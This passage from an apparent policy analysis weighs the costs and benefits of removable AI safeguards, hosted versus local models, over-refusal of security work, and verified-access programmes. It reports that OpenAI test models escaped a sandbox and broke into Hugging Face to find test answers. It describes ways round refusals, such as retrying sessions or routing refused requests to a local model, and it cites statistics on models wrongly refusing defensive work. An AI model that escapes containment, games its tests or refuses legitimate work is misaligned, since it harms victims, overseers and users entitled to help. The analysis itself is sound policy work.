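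Like model weights, the orchestrator could not be recalled after release. Its developer took down the original in October after reports of abuse, but copies, modified versions and a commercial edition remained available. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reported that Censys had found 1,465 hosts with the program's control panel open to the internet, and the FBI put the number at over 1,600. Like the Ollama scan, these counts leave out every copy behind a firewall and may include some that belong to legitimate testers. They also don't show where the model runs.

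The FBI warned in a December 5 notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), that attackers were using AI frameworks besides ARTEX and that their targets since October had included government and law enforcement.

Johnson describes another case from Eric Loui of CrowdStrike, a security company that tracks dozens of hacking groups using AI agents. An attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and simply asked an agent to find a way in. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in the organisation's systems. Loui said that many groups use older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome, and that an attacker who meets a refusal can start a new session and try again. Retrying would work on a hosted service as well as on a local copy, and Loui did not say which one was used in the Argentine case.

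### How often attackers use hosted models instead

These attacks all involved real victims and AI agents, but none of the accounts shows that the model ran on the attacker's own hardware. By contrast, there is direct evidence that people have misused hosted services. NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots, with their safeguards in place, to plan mass violence and create child sexual abuse material.

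Anthropic has also analysed attackers who used its own service, and found that people no longer need great technical skill to work through every stage of an attack. How dangerous the attackers were depended on the techniques they asked for, not on whether they used the API or a coding product. Only a provider with access to the requests can do this kind of analysis.

That access also biases the comparison. Suppose attackers carried out 100 attacks with hosted models and 100 with local ones, and investigators identified the model in half of the hosted cases but only 5% of the local ones. The public record would contain 50 hosted attacks and 5 local ones, although the true numbers were equal. Totals of banned accounts don't help much either, because they can cover every kind of breach of a company's terms, as Anthropic's does.

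This problem affects the FBI's evidence on ARTEX less, because that evidence comes from the attackers' own software rather than a provider's logs. It probably still over-represents attackers careless enough to let somebody examine their systems. At most, it shows that in the best-documented wave of attacks in 2026, many attackers chose cheap Chinese models and at least some of them relied on outside providers. It isn't enough to estimate what percentage of use was hosted or local.

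Shared services cost less, which gives attackers another reason to prefer hosted models for now. That preference could change quickly if the companies that host open-weight models began to check customers and block attacks. A determined attacker could respond by renting a server or buying hardware to run the same weights. Today's reports of hosted misuse are therefore a poor basis for estimating how many attackers would turn to private copies if hosted access became harder to get.

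## When is a safeguard worth keeping to the person who could remove it?

Someone who runs both a model and its orchestrator on their own hardware decides which of the remaining safeguards to keep. An attacker will want to remove them, but a software developer with ordinary work to do, such as the programmer whose payment page keeps crashing, has no such motive and will probably judge a safeguard like any other tool, by whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

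### The developer's sum

A developer who adds up the costs and benefits will keep a safeguard if

**B + A + pL + C ≥ F + R**

This inequality is simple bookkeeping and does not come from any study. Both sides are amounts of money over the same period, which is one working day in the examples below.

| Term | What it counts |
|---|---|
| B | Losses that the safeguard saves the developer, such as deleted files |
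| A | Any advantage in access or price that the developer gets only by keeping the safeguard |
| pL | The expected penalty for going without: the chance of a penalty (p) times its size (L) |
| C | The cost of removing the safeguard, spread over the days the developer then works without it |
| F | Friction: the time, money and interruption that the safeguard costs |
| R | The value of legitimate work that the safeguard wrongly refuses |

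Friction can be measured in coding agents, but invented figures are enough to show the calculation. Suppose an agent asks 100 permission questions a day and the developer takes 10 seconds to answer each one. That takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which costs $25 at $90 an hour. Suppose also that the questions prevent one $5,000 accident every 500 days, which is worth $10 a day. If the other terms are zero, the developer saves $15 a day by switching the check off.

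Now suppose a new version asks only about the 16 riskiest actions and still prevents the accident. At 25 cents a question, it costs $4 a day and is worth $10, so the developer keeps it. The check would be worth keeping with up to 40 questions a day, but the designer has to keep the questions that prevent accidents. If the designer cut 84 questions at random and the check then caught only 16% of accidents, it would be worth $1.60 a day, less than the $4 it costs.

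The other terms can change the result in either direction. A benefit worth $15 a day, or $300 over a month of 20 working days, would be just enough to make the 100-question version worth keeping. So would a one-in-a-thousand daily chance of a $15,000 penalty, which could come from legal liability. But if the 16-question version also wrongly blocks half an hour of good work every fifth day, it costs another $9 a day, and the developer is better off without it.

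Wrong refusals can matter most when the work is urgent. Commey describes how Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026. Hosted models refused to analyse the attackers' commands, so the security team ran its own copy of GLM-5.2 to finish the analysis.

The cost of removing a safeguard is the least dependable reason for keeping it. If the developer needs two hours to remove the 100-question check, removal costs $180 and pays for itself in 12 days. Once somebody publishes a script that does it in a minute, the cost drops to $1.50 for everyone.

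Real developers also have to guess most of these amounts, and their guesses are likely to be biased against the safeguard because its questions interrupt them every day and accidents are rare. If the chance of an accident is one in 500 each day, there is an 82% chance of no accident in 100 working days. A developer who judges the safeguard by experience will usually see months of interruptions and no benefit.

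### When it makes sense to ignore security advice

Computer users were making similar choices about security advice long before AI agents existed. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argued that users who ignore such advice are usually being rational, because everyone who follows it spends effort but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. Following the advice is worthwhile only if the effort is less than the reduction in the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. In the developer's sum, this means F must be smaller than B.

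Herley gives the example of an attack that affects 1% of users a year and takes ten hours of each victim's time. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes each per year. Even advice that stopped the attack completely would have to take less than one second a day to save users time overall.

Advice about phishing, in which criminals imitate a bank's website to steal passwords, failed this test. Experts told users to check web addresses, which Herley assumed would take a minute a day, or 365 minutes a year. Phishing affected about 0.37% of users a year, and at ten hours lost per victim, that was an average of 2.2 minutes per user. Following the advice would have taken 164 times as much time as the attacks did. Banks also generally refunded stolen money, which gave users even less reason to follow it.

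Herley thought security experts made this mistake because they looked at the worst case, while users responded to what usually happened. The experts also gave no weight to users' time. Anyone who designs a permission prompt could make the same two mistakes.

Herley's figures are averages for a whole population, and he did not test whether individuals weigh drawbacks and benefits in this way. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson tested this with a game in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (2018). They recruited 150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each a simulated bank account that could hold up to $5 of real money. They told players the chance that a simulated hacker would empty the account, which was 1%, 20% or 50%. Players could then choose two-factor authentication, which blocked either 50% or 90% of the hacks but required typing in a code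 from a text message at each login.

The researchers timed the players and valued their time at $4.97 an hour. They compared the cost of that time with the expected saving, which ranged from 2.5 cents in the safest game to $2.25 in the riskiest. In the first round, 48% of players made the choice that paid better, and in the second 58% did, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

Players did better when more was at risk. In the riskiest games, 63% chose well in the first round and 75% in the second. In the safest games, 33% did in the first round and 46% in the second. Two-factor authentication was never worth using in the safest games, so about two-thirds of the first-round players there chose wrongly by accepting it. Herley's account doesn't predict this. People respond to costs and risks, but only roughly, and they sometimes keep a safeguard they would be better off without.

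Players also tended to stick with their first choice. A player's decision in round one explained about 35% of the variation in round two. If developers behave the same way, they are more likely to keep a safeguard that is bearable on the first day, and if one annoys them enough to switch it off, they may leave it off even after its maker improves it. However, the game involved only $5, and the players knew the exact odds, which developers rarely do.

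Redmiles and colleagues also estimated the effect of offering two-factor authentication to Mechanical Turk workers. They assumed that a quarter of the workers had weak passwords and a 20% yearly risk of being hacked, while the rest had a 1% risk. If everyone used it, each 1,000 workers would lose $126 overall. If only those who stood to benefit used it, they would gain $96. The risks were arbitrary, but the same reasoning supports having an agent ask for approval before it changes a live customer database, but not before it edits a test file.

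### A limited budget for compliance

Developers usually face several safeguards at once, and each may make the others harder to tolerate. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. They proposed that each person has a limited budget of effort for security, which a company should manage as carefully as its money. If they are right, how burdensome a new check is depends partly on what people already put up with. A prompt that is no trouble on its own may be too much for someone who has already entered three passwords and waited for two scans.

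Seventeen interviews can only suggest an idea like this. Two of the same researchers later co-wrote *“Comply or Die” Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013), which drew on 126 interviews at an energy company and a survey with 1,256 responses. Half of the employees interviewed shared passwords so that colleagues could get into systems quickly. Fifty-three percent had put data they considered sensitive on personal, unencrypted USB drives, because the company's encrypted drives were slower and harder to use.

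The survey described a group that had to share restricted files before a deadline, when getting the right permissions would take about a week. The most popular answer, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the whole archive to everyone on the group's mailing list. The same people rated this as the second riskiest option, so they understood the danger. But missing the deadline was certain to hurt them, while a leak was only possible. More training about the risk would probably have changed little.

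Threats did not help much either, because companies rarely carried them out. One company said publicly that it would instantly dismiss anyone who broke its main security rules. If it had, it would have lost half its workforce every month. In the developer's calculation, L was very large but p was close to zero, so the expected penalty was also close to zero.

People who break a security rule may still care about security. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, analysed 118 interviews at a multinational company, probably the same one. All 118 employees knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Some replaced official controls they found unworkable with their own measures, which the researchers called shadow security. For instance, some employees who used unencrypted drives wiped them afterwards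 and believed this was enough, although deleted files are often easy to recover. A developer who switches off an agent's questions might similarly make a backup and feel safe. The backup would help if the agent deleted a file, but not if it sent a customer's data to the wrong address.

Interviews can't show how much effort contributes to this behaviour, because the controls that take the most effort may also differ in other ways. *Mitigating the Security Intention-Behavior Gap* (Jenkins, Durcikova and Nunamaker, 2021) reports three experiments with students that varied the effort. In the first, 80 students did office work for an imaginary company with five rules for strong passwords. Students who needed one password scored an average of 3.36 out of 5 for following the rules, while those who needed three different passwords averaged 1.70, or 49% less. In the second, with 147 students, having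 to set up and use a separate code generator lowered the score by 23%.

The third experiment concerned a rule against telling outsiders a client's name. Each of 156 students chatted with a bot posing as a printer salesperson, which asked who the printer was for. Some students saw a reminder of the rule just before the chat, and 90% of them obeyed it. Without the reminder, 51% did. This result is weaker evidence about effort, because a reminder also helps people who have forgotten the rule.

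In all three experiments, extra effort mattered most for students who had said they intended to follow the rules. Those with weaker intentions often broke the rules anyway. Friction may therefore reduce compliance most among the people who would otherwise keep a safeguard.

These studies give good evidence that people comply less when a rule takes more effort. They are weaker evidence for a budget in the strict sense, because none of them added a burden in one place and measured whether people then complied less elsewhere. Putting several safeguards behind one switch is still risky. Suppose the 16-question check, which gains the developer $6 a day, shares a switch with another check that costs $15 a day and saves $2. Together they lose the developer $7 a day, so the developer turns both off.

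### Harm that falls on other people

So far the sums have included only what the person choosing gains or loses, but an agent's mistakes and a model's misuse can also hurt people who have no say in the choice. Economists call this harm an externality. Herley illustrates it with a campaign of 350 million spam messages that brought in $2,731 of sales. If 1% of the messages reached an inbox and each wasted two seconds, the recipients lost 1,944 hours, worth about $28,000 at twice the US minimum wage. The spammer bore none of that loss, which was more than ten times the sales.

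In the invented example, suppose the accident that costs the developer $5,000 also costs customers $20,000. Spread over 500 days, that adds $40 a day to the losses. The 100-question check now prevents $50 of losses a day and costs $25, so the developer and customers together are better off with it. But the developer still pays $25 a day to save only $10, and so switches it off.

Commey uses a formula for the same problem in an AI laboratory, whose payoff is its profit minus a share χ (between 0 and 1) of the harm that its release causes. By the same formula, the developer keeps the 100-question check if 10 + 40χ is at least 25, so it would have to bear at least 37.5% of the customers' losses. A contract or a court could make it do so, but a better design might make that unnecessary, because the 16-question version is worth keeping even if the developer ignores the customers' losses.

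Safeguards against deliberate misuse are harder to make attractive. A permission prompt can save its user from a damaging accident, but a model's refusal to write malicious software does nothing for a developer who would never ask for any. For that developer, B is about zero, while F and R may not be. The entire benefit goes to other people, so the developer will keep the safeguard only if an advantage, a penalty or the difficulty of removing it outweighs the trouble it causes.

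### What removable safeguards are worth to society

A laboratory that publishes its weights can include safeguards even though anyone can remove them. Commey asks whether including them makes society better off, and uses a model to compare four policies: controlled access only, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, public weights with default safeguards, and public weights with minimal restrictions. A policy's welfare is its benefits minus the harm it allows, with later years counting for less, minus a one-off deduction for irreversible losses.

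For the two policies that publish the weights immediately, the simpler version of the model gives this difference in welfare (with Commey's labels shortened):

**W(safe) − W(min) = [δm − βfd + b(safe) − b(min)] / ρ + I(min) − I(safe)**

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| W(safe), W(min) | Welfare with default safeguards, and with minimal restrictions | to be found |
| δ | Share of opportunistic misuse that the safeguards deter | 0.62 |
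| m | Yearly harm from opportunistic misuse without them | 0.62 |
| β | Harm prevented by each unit of defensive capability | 1 |
| f | Share of that capability lost to the safeguards' friction | 0.13 |
| d | Defensive capability that open release provides | 1.50 |
| b(safe), b(min) | Other yearly benefits, such as privacy and competition | 0.34, 0.40 |
| ρ | Yearly discount rate, which reduces the weight of later years | 0.35 |
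| I(safe), I(min) | One-off cost of irreversible losses | 0.38, 0.52 |

Commey calls these inputs illustrative assumptions, and none of them was measured. The list gives no value for β, so setting it to 1 is a further assumption. d combines 0.95 for defenders' direct use of the model with 0.55 for what many independent defenders add by taking part.

With these values, the safeguards prevent 0.384 units of misuse a year (0.62 × 0.62). They reduce the benefits to defenders by 0.195 (0.13 × 1.50) and other benefits by 0.06, which leaves a yearly gain of 0.129. If that gain continues forever, its present value is 0.37 (0.129 ÷ 0.35). The reduction in irreversible losses adds 0.14, for a total advantage of about 0.51. The units are arbitrary, so only the sign and the relative sizes are meaningful.

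The advantage disappears if friction rises from 0.13 to about 0.25, or if the safeguards deter only a third of opportunistic misuse instead of 62%. If β is 2 instead of 1, so that defenders' work prevents twice as much harm, the result is slightly negative even with friction at 0.13. Removable safeguards can therefore be worth having, but whether they are depends on numbers nobody knows. Commey says researchers have yet to measure how much harm comes from attackers who need easy public access, or how often providers' controls block legitimate defensive work.

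In Commey's fuller model, where harm grows disproportionately as attackers pull ahead of defenders, default safeguards have an advantage of 0.84 over minimal restrictions. Early access for defenders does slightly better than both. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, public weights with safeguards were the best policy in 43.6% of cases and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they change considerably with the range of inputs. Minimal restrictions did best when there was very little misuse to deter.

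The formula also treats deterrence and friction as separate inputs, but high friction could eventually reduce deterrence. If safeguards frustrate legitimate users, some will remove them and publish the altered copies, and an opportunist who finds one doesn't need to remove anything. Hugging Face already had thousands of apparently uncensored models in 2025.

### Three groups of users

Making safeguards attractive does not stop determined misusers, who have the skill and motive to remove them or find another model. A capable criminal group will remove a model's refusals even if they rarely interfere with honest work. If such groups cause most of the serious harm, work on making safeguards attractive could look like a distraction.

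In Commey's model, sophisticated adversaries get the same use out of an AI model whether or not it comes with safeguards, so the harm they do cancels out when the two cases are compared. That harm may be far larger than the safeguards' benefit. If each unit of the adversaries' capability does one unit of harm, the illustrative inputs give a harm of 1.10 a year, or 3.14 in present value, compared with the safeguards' advantage of 0.51.

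A measure can be worthwhile without stopping the worst offenders if other measures deal with them. The three groups of users have different reasons for keeping or removing a safeguard, so each group needs a different approach.

Legitimate users want to finish their work, so they will keep a safeguard that saves them from accidents, rarely interrupts them and seldom refuses a proper request. They will also keep one that brings a discount or access to something they need. The most useful ways to encourage them are therefore to make safeguards less disruptive, reduce wrong refusals and offer better rewards. Penalties can also help, but only if someone enforces them.

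Opportunistic misusers, who misuse a model only if it is easy, never want the safeguard, so making it more convenient doesn't affect them. They weigh what they would gain from the misuse against the effort of getting around the safeguard. Suppose someone expects to make $20 from a petty scam and values an hour of effort at $30. If removing the refusals takes an hour, the scam isn't worth the trouble. If finding and downloading an altered copy takes five minutes, the effort comes to $2.50 and the safeguard doesn't deter them. Deterring this group therefore depends on how hard the safeguard is to get around, which includes how hard it is to find copies that someone else has already altered.

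Determined misusers will remove the safeguards anyway, so measures to stop them have to work outside the downloaded model. Commey recommends combining default safeguards with careful protection of weights before release, monitoring of hosted services, and investment in defenders. For example, a bank that has already fixed a flaw is safer from an attacker's agent, regardless of which safeguards the attacker has removed.

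People and tools can both move between the groups. ARTEX, for example, soon passed from authorised testers to attackers. A legitimate developer's altered model can reach an opportunist in the same way. If safeguards were less annoying, fewer people might make and share altered models, and opportunists might find fewer of them, though a determined misuser could still make one.

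## Why do legitimate developers leave hosted services, and what would keep them?

Developers who move to a model on private hardware leave behind nearly all of a hosted service's safeguards, whereas those who switch off an annoying permission prompt lose only that one. Providers therefore have good reason to find out why honest customers leave.

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of these developers' motives. It studies r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run and adapt open-weight models. The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments written between March 2023 and January 2025, used software to sort the posts into 56 topics, and kept the 23 topics relevant to their questions. From these they took the posts with the most comments, leaving out any that dealt only with closed models, operating-system trouble or particular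 consumer hardware. One researcher labelled the remaining 134 posts and 2,270 comments by theme and discussed the labels with the rest of the team.

### What users of local models value

Many members wanted control over a tool they depended on. One complained that unannounced updates to a hosted model had broken a workflow, and another said that the same prompt gave wildly different answers on the same service. Members also valued working offline and keeping code and personal data private. One member used language models in therapy and needed to run them locally to protect patients' privacy.

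Many resented limits on what they could ask. They called providers' safety filters paternalistic and used uncensored models for purposes including horror stories and erotic role-play. The members in the sample saw little danger in this because they expected bad actors to exist with or without open models.

The main deterrents to running models locally were complicated installation and weaker performance, including in languages other than English. Many people who share the forum's complaints about hosted services may therefore stay with them.

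The study is good evidence that these motives exist, but it doesn't show which are most common. Lee and colleagues did not count how many members held each view, and everyone on the forum already had an interest in local models. Choosing the most-discussed posts probably favoured subjects people like to argue about, such as censorship, over less contentious ones, such as billing. The posts also predate the events of 2026 that gave developers new reasons to leave.

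### When local use saves money

Two forum members' calculations differ on whether running models locally saves money. One member worked out that processing 8 billion tokens at home used $20 of electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest API. At a saving of $380 a batch, a $2,500 graphics card would pay for itself after seven batches. Another member calculated that a computer with Apple's M4 chip would have to run at full capacity for six years before it became cheaper than using OpenAI's models.

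Both could be right, because the answer depends on the hardware, the hosted model and the amount of work. Prices have also changed since the members wrote. Several members said they were freer to experiment without a bill for each request.

Investigators of computer break-ins are one group with enough work to keep the hardware busy. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia recommends local models to them because investigators process large volumes of data, much of it confidential, and run into hosted services' rate limits and content restrictions. DeGrazia teaches a course on local models, so she has a stake in their use, but she suggests switching between local and hosted models as the job requires.

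### Losing a model overnight

The US government order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 gave customers another reason to want their own copy of a model. SANS, a security training organisation, noted that Fable 5 had been on general sale for only days when the order came. Customers then went without it for 19 days.

The government acted after it received reports of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). A customer who followed every rule could still have lost the service because of a flaw someone else found. A second American provider would have given only partial protection, since the government also asked OpenAI to restrict the initial release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

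If a company's product would stop working without a model, that risk may justify keeping a downloaded one ready, even if it is weaker and rarely used. Governments could still ban companies from using certain open-weight models. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) discusses a possible US ban on Chinese models, which might contain hidden backdoors.

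The June order proves that the risk is real, but nobody seems to have measured how many customers moved to local models because of it.

### The Hugging Face investigation

A month later, Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, found that it could not use hosted models in an emergency. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks, and had deliberately made them less likely to refuse cybersecurity requests. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the models escaped the test enclosure through an unknown flaw in the one system that connected it to the internet. They then worked out that Hugging Face probably held the test's answers, and broke in on July 11 to look for them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion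 mainly to an unreleased research model.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the break-in from the victim's side. The company wrote it before anyone there knew where the attack came from. The intruder uploaded a dataset rigged to run commands on a server that processed it, stole credentials, and spread through several groups of internal machines over a weekend. An AI system that sorts security alerts helped staff notice the attack. By July 13 they had shut the intruder out but still had to find out what it had done.

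The log held 17,613 events, according to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. The team wanted AI agents to read the whole log, rebuild the timeline, list the stolen credentials, and separate real damage from decoys. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, explained on the SANS website that scattered code from OpenAI's test looked just like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face could not tell the two apart, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

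The team first sent leading models large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

The team then used its own infrastructure to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model about as capable at cybersecurity as a Claude model from February 2026. The analysis took hours instead of the days that Hugging Face says it would usually take. The stolen credentials in the log also stayed inside the company. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (2026) adds that the switch delayed the response but doesn't give a figure.

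As this case shows, a filter can work as designed and still refuse a legitimate request. The filter checks for attack commands, and an investigator's log is full of them. The text alone doesn't show whether the sender is the attacker or the victim. A customer may not need an "uncensored" model to avoid these refusals. Hugging Face does not mention altering GLM-5.2, so running an ordinary open-weight model without hosted filters may have been enough.

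One incident can't show how often this happens. Few customers submit thousands of live attack commands, and Hugging Face did not publish how many of its requests the providers blocked. It also had the processors and staff to run a very large model at short notice, which most companies lack. The company also has an interest in the story, because its business is built on open models and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had opposed restricting them before the attack, as Forlini points out. Besides complaining about refusals, Delangue said a company can't risk having its account flagged during an incident.

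### How often do models wrongly refuse security work?

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (March 2026) provides the most relevant measurement, based on 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition. The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%, although every one was legitimate. A safety-focused model refused 19.5%, a leading general model 10.2% and an open-source model 6.6%.

Switching to the open-source model would therefore have removed roughly a third to two-thirds of the refusals. The difference grows over a long task. If every request to a given model had the same independent chance of being refused, a ten-request investigation would finish without a refusal 11% of the time with the most cautious model and 51% of the time with the open-source one. Real refusals probably cluster around certain subjects, so some investigations would have few refusals and others would have many.

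The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained terms such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of prompts that meant the same thing without them. Defenders can't easily avoid these words. AppSec Santa (2026), a software security site, gives the example of a writer who asked Claude Code to explain how a worm stole login tokens. The tool refused to discuss the worm, even though it targeted Claude Code users.

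Filters added to a model can cause even more wrong refusals. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) tested several add-on defences on harmless prompts, and one of them made Google's Gemma refuse more than half of the prompts in one set. Those prompts were chosen because they sound dangerous, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary work. Results also varied so much between models that a defence's results on one don't reliably predict its results on another. A company that moves to a local model and adds its own filter could end up with more wrong refusals than before.

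None of these figures covers the hosted services of late 2026. The competition study came out before Anthropic added real-time cybersecurity classifiers to Claude Opus 4.7 in April, and there seems to be no published rate of wrong refusals for the current models. Cisco Talos advises security teams to measure their own rate. A team could replay a month of past work through the service to measure it and to judge whether a private model is worth the money.

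### Verified access for security professionals

If a filter can't tell a defender from an attacker by the text of a request, the provider can check who is asking. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported that OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers. TestingCatalog explained in April that individuals apply through ChatGPT and companies through OpenAI's sales staff, and that the least restricted tier goes first to vetted security firms, organisations and researchers. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI hoped to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered users in the highest tiers a model that refuses fewer security requests.

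OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, on November 5 to only a small number of approved customers because of fears about misuse, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

Anthropic publishes more detail about who qualifies and how long they wait. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, which replaced a single level of access in October:

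| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals with paid accounts | Two days | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems, and building tools for them | Organisations | Two weeks, but currently longer | Up to 75 |
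| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed together with the US government | None | Up to 25 |

The lowest tier covers the kind of work Hugging Face needed to do, but Anthropic warns that approved users in every tier may still have some requests wrongly refused.

There is little evidence of the programme's results. OpenAI added Hugging Face to the programme after the attack. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month through the company's work with defenders, which shows demand from one very large customer. We can't tell from this how many applicants the programme turns away, how much less often it wrongly refuses approved users, or whether any of them has misused the access. Providers could publish all three without revealing anything useful to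 attackers.

Verified access addresses the complaint about wrong refusals, but it makes approved accounts worth stealing. A thief who gets into one can use a capable model with fewer safeguards while benefiting from someone else's reputation. Anthropic therefore requires multi-factor authentication and, until December 15, lets members of the lowest tier use only access keys that expire within seven days. After that date, it will no longer allow these keys. Expiry limits how long a stolen key is useful, but a week is more than enough for an attack that takes hours.

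The checks can also exclude small teams. To get Red Team Access, a testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report or client reference. A skilled person working alone can apply only for the lowest tier. Companies can't yet get approval for products that let customers send their own prompts to the model. An open-weight model may be the only practical option for these developers, even if they would prefer to stay with a hosted service.

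### Emergency access for incident responders

A company in the middle of an attack can't wait for ordinary verification. When the models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days. If Hugging Face had applied on Monday, July 13, the day it shut the intruder out, it might not have had an answer until Wednesday, while the analysis took hours. Anthropic's current rules list no faster route for emergencies, so a company that wants help from a hosted model during an attack has to apply beforehand.

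A provider could approve incident-response firms in advance and let them open access for a client with one phone call. It could limit the access to three days and to reading logs and malicious code, with a member of its own staff watching. This would address refusals when they do the most harm. But an intruder who controls the victim's email could request access in the victim's name, and staff responding to what looks like an emergency would have less time to notice. Limiting access to analysis would only partly reduce the risk, because an explanation of how an attack works can also help someone repeat it.

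Lee, writing for SANS, doubts that companies should count on such arrangements and says they need an open-weight model they have already tested. Cisco Talos warns that the processors for such a model can take months to obtain and that most security teams have nobody who knows how to run them. It suggests that companies in the same industry might pay for one shared model, although they would all need it at once if an attack hit the whole industry.

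Another of its suggestions is for a company to keep using a hosted model but add software that detects refusals and passes those requests to a smaller model the company controls, a setup that would work just as well for an attacker. The provider keeps the customer's everyday work and still sees the requests it refused, but it can't see what happens next.

### Private deployment without data retention

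Verification does not help customers who leave to keep their data private, and it can make their position worse. Anthropic's programme normally requires members to let the company retain their data to look for misuse. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* application form excluded organisations with a zero-retention agreement, under which the provider does not store their requests. Anthropic has since made an exception for internal work by organisations that already hold an exemption from its retention rules. It also plans to let eligible members keep the logs in their own cloud accounts.

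A hosted model that doesn't retain data would suit a hospital or law firm that can't leave client data with a provider. Hugging Face would also have had less reason to worry about sending stolen credentials outside the company. Such a service would not satisfy someone who needs to work offline or doesn't trust the provider to delete anything.

The new risk is that nobody may notice misuse spread across many harmless-looking requests. If a thief took over a verified account with no data retention, the provider would lack the filters and records that might expose the theft. Keeping the logs with the customer is a reasonable compromise if the customer checks the warnings and the intruder can't delete them.

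### Clearer refusals and a way to appeal

Unexplained refusals are a smaller problem than lost access, but they are easier to fix. When Claude Code refused to discuss the worm, it cited Anthropic's usage policy and linked to the verification programme, so the writer at least knew why it had stopped and where to apply. A customer who gets only a vague apology may waste an hour rewording the request or decide that the model can't do the work.

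Approved users can also report blocks on legitimate work through a form in Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that one recipient posted in September. Anthropic promises to review each reported block but gives no deadline. A review that takes a week will improve the filter for later users but won't help someone who needed an answer the same day.

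Explanations can also help attackers. If a refusal identified the exact phrase that caused it, an attacker could reword the request until it went through. A provider can reduce this risk by telling everyone the general reason but giving the details only to verified users. It could also promise not to suspend an account while an appeal is open, which would address Delangue's worry about flagged accounts but give a real attacker more time.

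For developers who left because of unannounced changes, a provider could promise to keep each version of a model available for a fixed period and to give notice before retiring it. It could not safely promise the same for its filters, because it may need to close a newly discovered gap within days.

### Lower prices

Price cuts would keep some users who do a lot of routine work, but a provider could rarely match the cost of running hardware that users already own. For the forum member with 8 billion tokens to process, the cheapest API would have had to cut its price by 95% to match the electricity bill. A fixed monthly price might work better for people who want to experiment, because they wouldn't have to worry about running up a bill.

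Discounts could also persuade developers to keep safeguards. A provider might charge less to verified customers who let it keep logs, since their misuse should be easier to detect. But then only richer customers could afford privacy, and lower prices would also attract attackers. ARTEX's criminal users already chose Chinese models partly because they were cheap.

### Are hosted safeguards too blunt?

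Critics of the providers see the Hugging Face case as proof that safeguards now hurt defenders more than attackers. Cisco Talos argues that attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse, while defenders lose time to protection they don't need. It thinks this trade-off made sense when hosted models were far ahead, but no longer does. Forlini reported that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said on X that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese ones perform.

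Commey's model supports part of this argument. It shows that restricting an AI model gives skilled attackers an advantage whenever they find a substitute faster than defenders do. With his illustrative inputs, attackers take about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43, so defenders go without the capability for roughly four and a half months longer than attackers. The restriction puts opportunists at a disadvantage, because they have few other ways to get the capability and gain most when it becomes public.

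The same incident can also be used to argue for accepting some lost business. The intruders were AI models whose refusals OpenAI had reduced, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The company wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. A filter that accepted its log without checking who sent it would also have accepted the same commands from an attacker asking for help.

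Whether a filter is worth its wrong refusals depends on how many blocked attackers give up. Suppose a hosted service receives 10,000 security requests, of which 100 come from attackers. Its filter blocks 90 of those and, at the 12.2% rate from *Defensive Refusal Bias*, 1,208 legitimate ones. If each wrong refusal wastes ten minutes of work worth $90 an hour, together they cost about $18,000. The filter is worth having if each blocked attack would have done more than about $200 of harm, which is a small amount for an attack on a company. But if nine out of ten blocked attackers succeed with another model, that figure rises to about $2,000. It rises further in an emergency, when a wrong refusal can cost far more than $15.

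Apart from the refusal rate, these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the share of attackers who give up. But the evidence supports treating known and unknown customers differently. If a provider has already checked an incident responder's identity and employer, it ignores its best information when it blocks the work because of words like "payload". A refusal with a quick route to verification is easier to defend when the customer is a stranger with a new account and a log full of attack commands, even though some honest strangers will download a model instead.

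## Which agent safety features do developers leave switched on?

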